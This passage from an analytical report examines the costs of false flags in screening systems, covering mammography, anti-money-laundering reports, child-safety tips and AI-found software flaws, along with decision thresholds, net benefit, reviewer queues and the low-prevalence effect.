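The Danish results may overstate the harm because four of the 12 measures count any change in outlook, so a woman who came to value her life more scored as badly as one who became more pessimistic. One of these four produced the study's most striking result, that after six months women with false positives had changed their outlook on life about as much as women with cancer. The American results may understate the harm because some women had already been cleared before their first interview.

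Evidence is mixed on whether a false flag does more harm the longer it goes uncorrected. *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography* (Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen, 2015) found that Danish women who waited longer for the all-clear were not significantly more distressed afterwards. The study divided only 272 women into four groups by waiting time, so it could have missed a moderate effect. In HIV screening, false positives that went uncorrected for a long time led to depression, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, according to research cited in *Predictors for psychosocial consequences of screening for liver diseases* (Fichtner, Maun and Farin-Glattacker, 2025).

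A false positive can also put women off later screening. *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (2024) analysed 3.5 million American mammograms. About 77% of women came back after a normal result. The share was 2 percentage points lower after a false positive that required only more images, 10 points lower after a recommended biopsy and 16 points lower when doctors asked the woman to return early for a follow-up scan. Some of the women who did not return may have gone to clinics outside the study. In Tosteson's survey, by contrast, 26% of women with false positives said they felt more likely to attend in future, against 14% of the others, but attendance records are better evidence than stated intentions. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* reports that women who have had a false positive are more likely than others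 to develop breast cancer in the following decade, so a full estimate of the harm should include the cancers that screening misses because these women stayed away.

### When a flag is worth acting on

Suppose that acting on a true case brings a benefit B, and acting on a false one does harm C, both compared with not acting. If the probability that a flag is correct is p, acting brings an average benefit of p × B and does average harm of (1 − p) × C. Acting is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

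p × B > (1 − p) × C

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (B + C) > C, and therefore:

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, so the threshold is 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%.

The rule also works in reverse, so a threshold shows how someone weighs a missed case against a false flag. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He must think a missed cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the ratio at a 5% threshold as 19 to 1.

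Breast radiologists use a much lower threshold. Their standard rating system, BI-RADS, recommends a follow-up scan when the probability of cancer is 2% or less, and usually a biopsy when it is higher. A 2% threshold implies that finding a cancer is worth 49 unnecessary biopsies. Since the alternative is another scan within months, B here is only the benefit of finding the cancer now rather than at that scan, so 49 seems high. Wang and colleagues want stricter criteria for biopsies when the probability of cancer is between 2 and 10%. At one centre, 44.5% of 2,433 biopsied cases were in this range, and 8.8% of those were cancer. On average, such biopsies are clearly worthwhile if B is 49 times C, but not quite worthwhile if B is 9 times C.

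### Net benefit

*Decision curve analysis* applies this reasoning to a whole programme. It counts each true flag as one unit of benefit and subtracts the false flags after converting them to the same unit. With n for the number of people examined and t for the threshold:

net benefit = (true flags / n) − (false flags / n) × [t / (1 − t)]

The last bracket equals C / B. At a threshold of 10% it is one-ninth, so nine false flags cancel out one true flag.

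Adding 90,000 lower-risk people to the original 10,000 did net harm when a found case was worth eight false flags, and it still does at nine. In units of C, the net benefit is 90 × 9 − 99, or 711, for the original group and 81 × 9 − 899, or −170, for the added group. The extension does net harm even though the pooled PPV of 15% is above the 10% threshold.

*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares each system with treating everyone and treating no one. In the added group, acting on everyone would score about −89,000 units, and acting on no one would score zero. The system does far better than acting on everyone but worse than acting on no one.

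The result depends on the threshold, and a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. The table shows each group's total net benefit in units of B, the benefit of finding one case.

| Threshold | False flags that cancel out one found case | Original 10,000 people | Added 90,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 88 | 63 |
| 5% | 19 | 85 | 34 |
| 10% | 9 | 79 | −19 |
| 20% | 4 | 65 | −144 |
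| 50% | 1 | −9 | −818 |

The extension is worthwhile only for people who think finding one case is worth more than 11 false flags. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* argues for showing a range of thresholds, because a single threshold reflects only one preference. People who disagree about the extension can then see whether they disagree about the system's performance or about the value of finding a case.

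The added group's PPV of 8% is also an average over stronger and weaker flags. If the system scores each person, some of those flagged may have a probability of disease above 10%, and acting on those flags alone could make the extension worthwhile. The cut-off would have to be stricter than in the original group, because the same score means a lower probability of disease where the disease is rarer.

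The sum leaves out several factors that can change the answer. The examination itself may harm everyone who has it. If that harm is 1% of C, it subtracts 100 units from the original group's total and 900 from the added group's. The sum also counts overdiagnosis as a benefit. If 18 of the 90 true flags in the original group are overdiagnosis, and each does as much harm as five false flags, the total falls from 711 to 459. Finally, the sum leaves out the cost of running the programme and counts the thousandth false flag as no more harmful than the first, though it probably does more harm if staff can't keep up.

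### Adding a second test

An independent second test can make the net benefit of this extension positive, even if it is less specific than the first. Suppose the 980 people flagged in the added group take a second test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It would confirm 73 of the 81 true flags and only 45 of the 899 false ones, raising PPV from 8% to 62% and net benefit from −170 to 612 units. The second test also does some harm, but even if its harm to each of the 980 people were a tenth of that from a false flag, the net benefit would still be 514 units.

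Independence is a strong assumption when both tests are AI models. Two models trained on similar images learn from the same labels, including the wrong ones, and may both lack examples of the same harmless abnormality. If one model flags a harmless scar as a tumour, the other may well do the same. The next table assumes that the second model automatically repeats some share of the first one's false flags and clears 95% of the rest.

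| Share of false flags repeated | False flags left | PPV | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 62% | 612 |
| 20% | 216 | 25% | 441 |
| 50% | 472 | 13% | 185 |
| All | 899 | 7.5% | −242 |

In the last row, the second model makes the results worse because it removes no false flags and loses eight true cases. An organisation could not tell this from the model's published specificity. A model with a specificity of 95% wrongly flags about 4,500 of the 89,910 healthy people in this group, and all 899 of the first model's false flags could be among them. The organisation has to run the second model on cases that the first is known to have got wrong to find out whether they make the same errors.

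A check that uses different information is more likely to be independent. A biopsy examines cells, while a mammogram provides only an X-ray image. An officer who rereads a number plate can catch a camera's misread, but rereading won't reveal that a stolen-car entry is out of date, because the officer and the camera rely on the same list.

UK Biobank tried a two-stage check on its 1,000 volunteers. The radiographers who operated the scanners flagged anything worrying they happened to notice, and radiologists then reviewed only those scans. The radiographers flagged 66 people, and the radiologists confirmed 18. Five of the 18 had a serious condition, so PPV was 28%, compared with 12% when radiologists checked everyone. False positives fell from 158 to 13, but the two-stage check missed 16 of the 21 serious conditions.

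If a found condition is worth nine false positives, the two methods are nearly equal, at 32 units for the two-stage check and 31 for the full one. UK Biobank chose the two-stage check for its planned 100,000 volunteers. Gibson and colleagues justified this partly by the burden on public health services and partly by doubts about how much early diagnosis helps. In the formula, their reasons imply a larger C and a smaller B than supporters of a full check would use. The comparison rests on few serious cases, and radiographers trained to look for disease might have missed fewer of them.

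### AI mammogram reading in Singapore

*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to compare three ways of reading mammograms. The simulation follows 10,000 women from the age of 50, who are offered screening every two years until 69, and assumes 40% attendance. In the standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the hybrid, AI replaces one of them and another radiologist settles disagreements. In the third, AI decides alone. The study measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health.

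| | Two radiologists | AI and a radiologist | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 69.1% | 71.5% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 96.8% | 89.3% |
| False positives | 1,761 | 1,225 | 4,096 |
| Cancers missed at screening | 144 | 131 | 85 |
| QALYs gained over two radiologists | – | 15.9 | 72.0 |
| Change in cost (Singapore dollars) | – | −316,000 | +1,350,000 |

AI alone gave the greatest health gain and 2.3 times as many false positives as two radiologists. (Goh and colleagues call this a threefold increase and credit AI alone with the fewest late-stage cancers, but their table lists 126 for AI alone and 116 for two radiologists.) They prefer the hybrid, which improved health and saved money, but their figures do not clearly support that preference. Moving from the hybrid to AI alone gains another 56 QALYs at about $29,700 each, well below the $50,000 that they treat as good value.

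The case for the hybrid depends on harm that the model appears to leave out. The model's quality-of-life weights describe stages of cancer, so it seems to count only the cost of further tests after a false positive. AI alone produces 2,871 more false positives than the hybrid. If each one took away about seven days of full health, AI alone's 56-QALY advantage would disappear. With its extra spending included, at $50,000 per QALY, a loss of about three days would make the hybrid the better choice.

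The comparison therefore depends heavily on the disputed studies of anxiety. A woman who loses 1% of her quality of life for three years loses about 11 days of full health. Tosteson and colleagues found no measurable loss, but a general questionnaire given to about 1,200 women could easily miss a loss that small. If the lasting distress in the Danish finding amounts to even a third of that loss, the hybrid is the better choice.

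### Who decides what B and C are

The American philosopher Charles Peirce proposed an early version of net benefit, with a "profit" for each correct decision and a "loss" for each false positive. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* points out that in most applications nobody can measure either value. Somebody still has to choose them, and often does so unknowingly by setting a cut-off in the software.

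Whoever sets the threshold may not bear the harm of a false flag. Suppose a correct fraud flag saves a bank £900 and a false one costs it £100 in staff time. The bank's threshold is then a 10% probability of fraud. If a false flag also freezes a customer's account and costs the customer £800 in missed payments and fees, the total cost of a false flag, C, is £900 and the threshold should be 50%. A bank that counts only its own costs will therefore freeze accounts at a 10% probability of fraud when it should require 50%.

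Doctors' incentives can have the same effect. Among the internists in Ganguli's survey who investigated their latest unexpected finding, 31% gave fear of a lawsuit as a reason. A patient can sue over a missed cancer far more easily than over a needless scan, so a cautious doctor acts at a lower probability of cancer than the patient might choose.

Asking those affected helps, but the answers depend on the question. In Tosteson's survey, 81% of women would rather have a new mammogram that gave fewer false positives than one that squeezed the breast less. Most would travel up to four hours for a test with fewer false positives, but only about one in ten would travel far enough to stay overnight. Of the UK Biobank volunteers told about a possible problem, 98% were glad to know, including nearly all of those with false positives. But their family doctors judged that 34 of 75 patients with false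 positives had suffered net harm. The volunteers with false positives may have been glad partly because they had just escaped a serious diagnosis.

An organisation can at least publish the ratio its threshold implies. Few people have an opinion on a 2% threshold, but many could say whether finding one cancer now is worth 49 unnecessary biopsies.

### When the same people are flagged repeatedly

Net benefit adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. A hundred false flags count the same whether they fall on a hundred people once each or on ten people ten times each. The 4,096 false positives in the Singapore study, for example, are counted per mammogram, so one woman can account for several.

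American mammography may show such repetition. About 11% of women have a false positive at a single screening, according to *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result*. If these errors occurred at random, 69% of women would have at least one over ten screenings, but the figure in the American data cited earlier is 50 to 56%. This may be because the same women, such as those with dense breasts, are recalled repeatedly, or because false positives become rarer once radiologists have earlier images for comparison. In Europe, where the rate is about 2.5% per screening, random errors would affect 22% of women over ten screenings, which is close to the reported figure of one in five.

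A repeated error may also do more harm than the first. Wang and colleagues report that the share of women returning for screening fell to 56% after two false positives in a row, compared with 61 to 67% after one that led to early follow-up or a recommended biopsy. The harm also varies between people, with attendance falling most among Asian and Hispanic women, by 20 to 25 percentage points after a false positive with early follow-up. In a German survey of 487 people screened for liver disease, Fichtner and colleagues found more distress from screening among those with little social support, low social status or serious illness. Only 19 of the 487 had screened positive, so the survey doesn't show who suffers most from a false flag.

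In other settings, the same weakness in the data can cause one person to be wrongly flagged indefinitely. A driver whose plate differs by one character from that of a stolen car may be stopped every week, even if the police force's average error rate is very low. An organisation should therefore count both its total false flags and how many people it has wrongly flagged once, twice and more often, and use a higher C for repeat errors.

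## Comparing the flow of flags with the capacity to resolve them

The net-benefit formula is reliable only while reviewers can keep up with the flags. *Review capacity* is the number of flags that reviewers can resolve properly in a given time. Once incoming flags exceed this capacity, each new one delays or weakens the review of the others.

### Backlogs and waiting times

Ten reviewers who each work 390 minutes a day have 3,900 minutes between them, enough to resolve 260 flags if a proper review takes 15 minutes. At 400 flags a day, proper review would take 6,000 minutes, so either the backlog grows by 140 flags a day or the time per flag falls below 10 minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the condition for proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available.

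Delays grow with the backlog. By Little's law, a basic result about queues, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of items resolved per day. After 20 working days at 400 flags a day, the backlog is 2,800 flags and a new flag waits nearly 11 days.

Delays also lengthen before flags exceed capacity, because flags arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest queue model, with random arrivals and random review times:

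average time to resolution = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

At 200 flags a day, the average time to resolution is 1/60 of a working day, or 6.5 minutes. At 250 flags a day, it is 1/10 of a working day, or 39 minutes. A 25% increase in flags therefore multiplies the average time to resolution by six.

This formula treats the team as one reviewer who spends 1.5 minutes on each flag. A version for ten people working in parallel, each averaging 15 minutes per flag, gives a smaller increase in total time, from 17 minutes to 49. But the wait before anyone opens a flag rises from 2 minutes to 34.

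| Flags per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time, simplest model | Average time, ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 77% | 6.5 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 230 | 88% | 13 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 250 | 96% | 39 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 259 | 99.6% | 1 working day | 1 working day |

Reviewers need spare capacity because they can't carry unused time from a quiet hour into a busy one. If a software update produces 100 extra flags overnight, a team with room for 60 more a day clears them in under two days, while a team with room for 10 more needs ten days. A manager who sees reviewers idle for a quarter of the time may be tempted to lower the threshold for flagging until everyone is busy, but this will cause long delays.

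Hiring helps only temporarily if the number of flags keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, 200 flags a day become 260 after one year, which uses up the team's capacity. Naito calculates that doubling capacity at that growth rate postpones the overload by only 2.6 years.

### How excess flags hide true cases

Suppose a system receives 30 true cases a day and raises 200 flags, 20 of them correct. Its owners lower the threshold, and it now raises 400 flags a day, 24 of them correct. The system's sensitivity has risen from 67% to 80%, but the team reviewing the flags can still resolve only 260 a day.

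| | Old threshold | New threshold, flags in order of arrival | New threshold, highest scores first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per day | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| True cases flagged | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Flags resolved | 200 | 260 | 260 |
| True cases resolved | 20 | 16 | 21 |
| Share of the 30 true cases resolved | 67% | 52% | 71% |

If reviewers take flags in order of arrival, they resolve fewer true cases with the more sensitive software. The other eight true cases a day stay in the backlog. For a patient with a growing tumour or a bank trying to stop a payment, a flag that nobody opens in time is a false negative. An audit of the software alone would miss this loss, because the software did flag those cases.

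Sorting flags by score recovers the loss if the scores track the probability of a true case. But the team then never opens each day's 140 lowest-scoring flags, so the effective threshold depends on the number of staff rather than the setting in the software.

The team could instead open all 400 flags and spend less than 10 minutes on each. If haste made reviewers miss more than one in six true cases, they would resolve fewer than before. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less likely to be valid. Fatigue may cause further misses.

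### The "crying wolf" model

Money-laundering reports show how people can raise too many flags even when they behave sensibly. American banks must file a *suspicious activity report* (SAR) with the government when they suspect that a transaction involves crime. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models a government that fines banks for not reporting transactions that prosecutors later show to be money laundering, but does not penalize them for reporting innocent customers.

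In the model, the bank monitors a transaction and gets a signal that is either suspicious or reassuring. The signal is sometimes wrong, so even a reassuring one leaves some chance of laundering. The bank files a report when the expected fine for silence exceeds the cost of filing:

probability of laundering × probability that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of a report

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of 100,000 transactions are laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, a report costs the bank $100, and the government would uncover 10% of the laundering that banks did not report. A transaction with a suspicious signal then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, so the bank saves money by reporting it once the fine for unreported laundering exceeds $12,000. A transaction with a reassuring signal has only a 0.11% chance, but the bank reports it too once the fine exceeds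 $892,000.

| Fine | What the bank reports | Reports | Laundering among them | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $12,000 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | – |
| $12,000 to $892,000 | Suspicious signals | 10,800 | 900 | 8.3% |
| Over $892,000 | Everything | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

(Including the cost of monitoring would raise the lower limit.) If investigators can examine 5,000 reports, they find about 417 cases of laundering at the middle level of fines and 50 at the highest. When every transaction is reported, investigators know no more about where to look than when none are. In the model, prosecutions therefore rise as fines increase and then fall back to where they started.

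The conclusion depends on assuming that a report can't convey how strong the bank's suspicion is. If banks attached an honest score to each report, investigators could start with the most suspicious cases, and the extra reports would do little damage. Real SARs contain a written account of the suspicion, so they carry more information than the model allows. But reading that account takes time, and a bank that files to protect itself has little reason to admit that a case is weak.

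AI can lead a bank to report everything even if the law doesn't change. The upper limit, the fine above which the bank does this, is proportional to the cost of filing. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the limit would fall to $89,200. Thomson Reuters quotes a practitioner who expects AI agents to guarantee more SARs, but "not necessarily better" ones.

### Testing the model on suspicious activity reports

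The early American record fits the model. In a draft of the paper, Takáts (2006) found that annual SAR filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Fines also rose steeply, yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, warned that banks were filing them regardless of suspicion. But these are a few years of national totals, and the September 2001 attacks changed much else about law enforcement in that period.

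By contrast, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The two findings are compatible if Italian banks had been reporting too little, since the model predicts that moderate pressure improves reporting.

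U.S. filings of suspicious activity reports (SARs) rose 12%, from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). But filings by British firms fell from a peak of 901,000 in the year to March 2022 to about 867,000 in the year to March 2025, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*.

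It is much harder to find out how many of the reports investigators use. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, studied about 640,000 SARs from 2017 and found that about 4% led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Banks may not know when an investigator reads a report without contacting them, so the true share could be higher. In fiscal 2025, people under investigation in five FBI programmes appeared in about 20,000 SARs, or 0.4% of the year's total. That is a minimum, because more than 460 agencies can search the database.

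The crying-wolf model concerns the share of reports that lead to an investigation, but people often cite the share of investigations that began with a report instead. In fiscal 2025, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, opened 11.7% of their investigations because of a bank secrecy filing, a category that also includes routine reports of large cash transactions. SARs prompted 89.3% of those investigations, or about 10% of the total. The Cato Institute (2026), a critic of the reporting system, says the filings' value to IRS investigators has declined for four years in a row. Dilution would produce such a decline, but the share of investigations that began with a filing would also fall if investigators received more leads from elsewhere.

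According to the same IRS data, the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases opened that year already appeared in at least one filing. Investigators mostly search the reports for people they already suspect, a use that the model leaves out. An extra report does less harm in a searchable archive than in a queue that someone has to read. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) notes that some agencies have trouble defining what it means to "use" a report. The evidence for dilution is therefore suggestive at best.

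Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, to charge banks for the attention they take up. American regulators have moved towards the first idea. A rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April would let regulators take certain actions against a bank with a properly established programme only for the most serious failures in running it. Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate in October over whether the proposal would make supervision smarter or weaker. In the model, either could happen. If banks are filing out of fear, reducing the pressure on them stops needless reports, but reducing it too far makes them stop monitoring altogether.

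### The dispute over Meta's child-safety reports

American law requires online platforms to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs this service and passes the reports to police, including regional task forces on internet crimes against children. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty from abuse images to the enticement and sex trafficking of children, and raised the fines for failing to report. Changes of this kind lead to over-reporting in Takáts's model.

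Meta sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take more than 1,900 full-time reviewers. In March 2026 Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked NCMEC about the quality of platforms' reports. He quoted NCMEC's own statement that some reports held too little information to show where an offence had occurred or which police force should handle it (Grassley, 2026). NCMEC answered that millions of reports from the industry lacked basic information and wasted "valuable and limited law enforcement resources" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, 2026).

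Meta (2026) replied in a letter of 19 May that NCMEC had left out much of the context, but it confirmed several of the complaints. Its wider scanning of Instagram had produced a wave of duplicate reports in mid-2025, and a technical fault had put violent images unrelated to children into some reports. Investigators had also told Meta that they could not act on some reports about users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software had predicted were children. These reports didn't explain the prediction well enough for a judge to approve a search warrant, and police said they lacked the staff to check on the welfare of all these users without more evidence.

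Meta attributed the surge in enticement reports partly to the REPORT Act. To reduce the load, it groups copies of the same viral image into one report. In September 2025 it also began labelling sexualised conversations without aggravating factors as a separate, lower-priority category, which NCMEC was supposed to pass on for information only. Because of a coding error at NCMEC, these reports went straight to the task forces. Meta says that fixing the error cut the number of reports reaching them by about 45%, excluding reports of abuse images.

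That percentage comes from Meta, which was defending itself in a letter to a Senate inquiry. But NCMEC later told Grassley that all eight companies in the inquiry, including Meta, had significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Grouping copies and routing weak reports elsewhere both preserve evidence, so they can shorten a queue at little risk to children. But if the software labels a dangerous conversation as low priority, nobody may read it in time.

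### AI-found software flaws

Software companies invite outsiders to report security flaws, and many pay for the reports. In *triage*, skilled staff check whether each reported flaw is real and how serious it is. Ellis (2026) writes in *Needle problem?* that AI has made reports almost free to produce and real flaws much easier to find, so valid and invalid reports have both grown about tenfold. Ellis helped build the triage system at Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for others.

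At a conference that Ellis attended, Microsoft said its submissions had increased tenfold to around 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and since fallen to 24%, but an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw does not exist. At 24%, that takes at least 2,400 hours a month, or the full working time of about 18 engineers. At a tenth of the volume and the peak rate of 42%, it would have taken at least 420 hours a month, or about three engineers.

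The valid reports create a second queue, for repairs. At the current rate, 7,600 submissions a month contain something that may need fixing. If developers could repair 5,000 a month (an invented figure), the list of known but unfixed flaws would grow by 2,600 a month, however well triage worked.

Ellis says that Bugcrowd designed its queues to miss almost no real flaws, so a skilled person spent time on every plausible report. A false positive wastes an hour, while a missed flaw may lead to a break-in. If the reviewer has no better use for the hour, even a small chance of a real flaw justifies spending it, by the threshold rule p > C / (B + C). But when the queue is full, checking a doubtful report means leaving a more promising one unread, so C includes the expected benefit of checking that other report. An organisation with a backlog should therefore use a higher threshold than one with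 staff to spare.

### Do unexploited flaws resemble overdiagnosis?

Attackers exploit only a small minority of known flaws. Repairing a flaw that nobody would have exploited is technically correct but has no benefit. It also takes developers' time, and a hasty repair can break working software. As with tumours, nobody can be sure in advance which flaws are harmless. An unexploited flaw may be one that attackers would never have used, or one that somebody repaired in time.

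The comparison with tumours fails because finding a software flaw can change what happens to it, whereas a tumour grows at the same rate whether or not a doctor has seen it. When a company publishes a repair, attackers can study it to learn how to break into machines that don't have it yet. Attackers also have AI tools, which may let them exploit flaws that were once too much trouble. Past rates of exploitation could therefore make today's flaws look safer than they are.

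A software fix protects everyone who installs it, while treating a patient helps only that patient. A low rate of exploitation is therefore a weaker reason to ignore software flaws than a high rate of overdiagnosis is to avoid a scan.

When a company can't repair every flaw it knows about, the main harm of spending a repair on a harmless flaw is that a dangerous one has to wait. Suppose a company has 1,000 known flaws, of which attackers will exploit 20, and can repair 200. If it chooses at random, it will repair about four of the 20. If it starts with flaws in widely used programs that attackers can reach over the internet, it might repair 15. Finding another 1,000 flaws would help only if the company could prioritize them at least as well.

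### Capacity before screening

Medicine has had a rule for this problem since 1968, when Wilson and Jungner wrote *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* for the World Health Organization. Their ten criteria for a screening programme include an accepted treatment for people found to have the disease and available facilities for diagnosis and treatment. If a programme finds cancers faster than surgeons can operate, some patients learn they have cancer and then wait longer for surgery. The programme may also delay surgery for people who went to the doctor with symptoms.

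Outside medicine, "diagnosis" means finding out whether a flag is correct, and "treatment" means acting usefully on it. Both need enough staff with access to the evidence. The agencies that used SAVE, for example, left most of their further checks unfinished. Before launch, an organisation should compare the expected number of flags with its capacity at each stage, because adding capacity at one stage can simply move the backlog to the next.

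In theory, 16 reviewers are just enough to handle 400 flags a day at 15 minutes each. But they would be busy 96% of the time, the same as ten reviewers handling 250 flags a day. Bringing the load back to 77% would take 20 reviewers, and more if they also handle appeals or train new colleagues.

Applied strictly, the rule could exclude useful systems. The team of ten did slightly better with 400 flags than with 200, as long as it started with the highest scores. An owner who learns of a software flaw that nobody can yet repair can still disconnect the machine. These exceptions depend on reliable scores or on a useful response short of resolving the flag. Without either, an organisation should start with only as many flags as its staff can resolve.

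### Limits on inflow

An organisation that runs its own detector can reduce the flow by raising the threshold for a flag or examining fewer people. It can also limit how many cases it opens, as with the weekly cap on inquiries in the UK Child Benefit scheme. Someone who receives reports from the public has less control, because anyone with an AI tool can send more. Naito confines the argument for caps to systems that are open to the public in this way and excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a hospital's own staff.

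Any cap on flags excludes some true cases, and how many depends on how the excluded flags are chosen. In the example with 400 flags and 24 true cases, excluding 140 flags at random loses about eight true cases a day, while excluding the 140 with the lowest scores loses about three.

Dollar limits are easy to apply but crude. American banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more and cash transactions above $10,000. According to GAO, FinCEN calculated that doubling both amounts would have cut banks' suspicious activity reports by 21% and their cash reports by 65% in 2018. The case for a higher limit is strongest for cash reports, which banks file whether or not anything looks suspicious. In fiscal 2023, law enforcement agencies opened less than 3% of the cash reports filed over the previous decade. If the cash limit had kept pace with inflation since 1972, it would have been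 about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports.

Some of the cash reports lost under a higher limit would have mattered. In GAO's survey, an estimated 90% of agencies could have used SARs in their place, but only 64% could have done so about as efficiently. Officials also said the $10,000 limit helps them because criminals split up deposits to avoid it, and the splitting is itself suspicious. Banks report this pattern more than 900,000 times a year. With a higher limit, some of those people could deposit their cash without splitting it or triggering any report.

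Limits on who can submit, and how much, have spread with AI. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month, as Naito notes, and some companies now restrict flaw reports from AI users or from people without a track record. Ellis accepts such rules as a temporary measure but considers them the wrong long-term answer. A real flaw is dangerous no matter who finds it, and a newcomer whom the company turns away may sell or publish it. A limit per person is also hardest on the most productive honest researchers, unless the company raises it for people whose earlier reports proved correct.

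Senders adapt to whatever measure the receiver uses to limit submissions. When the European Patent Office began charging more for applications with many claims, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. AI can now rewrite a document to fit almost any limit on length or number. The US patent office tried a firm limit on claims in 2007, but applicants challenged it in court and the office withdrew it two years later.

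Naito proposes capping total review time and scoring each submission on how much work it will cause, based on features such as its length. Anyone exceeding the ordinary limits would have to spend their own time waiting, so that wealthy senders could not pay to send more. In Naito's simulation, these rules postpone overload by a median of three years compared with improving review alone. The simulation uses assumed growth rates, and most of its runs show no advantage if the rules' effect on workload fades within about six years.

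A cap ensures that reviewers have enough time for what they read, but the queue may still be long. If the demand for review starts at capacity and grows by 30% a year while capacity stays fixed, the organisation can accept only 35% of the work after four years and 7% after ten. Unless it can identify valid submissions before anyone reads them, it will be turning away 93% of those too by the tenth year.

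## Testing whether reviewers still catch errors

Reviewers who have 15 minutes for every flag can still miss errors. People overlook things that rarely appear, approve by habit after a long run of harmless cases, and accept a machine's answer when they should check it. These failures don't create a backlog, so an organisation has to test for them.

### Missing what is rare

The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency of people to miss targets more often when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who searched cluttered displays resembling X-rayed baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained a target and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota's *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Some of these misses are slips by people used to pressing "no".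 But Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) cites experiments in which letting people correct their answers removed the effect in easy searches and not in difficult ones.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect in professionals at work. Over nine months they inserted 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists. Cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3% to 1% of cases. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer.

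| | Hospital (1% prevalence) | Laboratory (50% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Clear mammograms wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The hospital radiologists missed 15 cancers, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those. But the two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew that no patient was waiting and that a false flag had no consequences, so they may have flagged cases more freely. The 30% miss rate is also not typical, because the researchers included some cancers that an earlier reader had overlooked.

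The effect seems to depend on how rare each kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even if half the flags in a queue are correct, a reviewer may see a particular kind of true case only once a year.

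Professional airport screeners show the low-prevalence effect in experiments too, though their normal work may weaken it. In *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) point out that screeners also look for ordinary banned items, which turn up much more often than bombs. Many airports also add images of fake weapons to scans of real bags.

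### How rarity changes a reviewer's criterion

When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they say that a target is present. Psychologists call the required strength of evidence the *criterion*. They distinguish it from how well a person can tell targets from other things, which they call "sensitivity" or d′. This report uses *discrimination* instead, because "sensitivity" also means the share of true cases flagged.

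*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a target prevalence of 1 to 30% and one of about 50%. At low prevalence, people's criterion for reporting a target was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change measurably.

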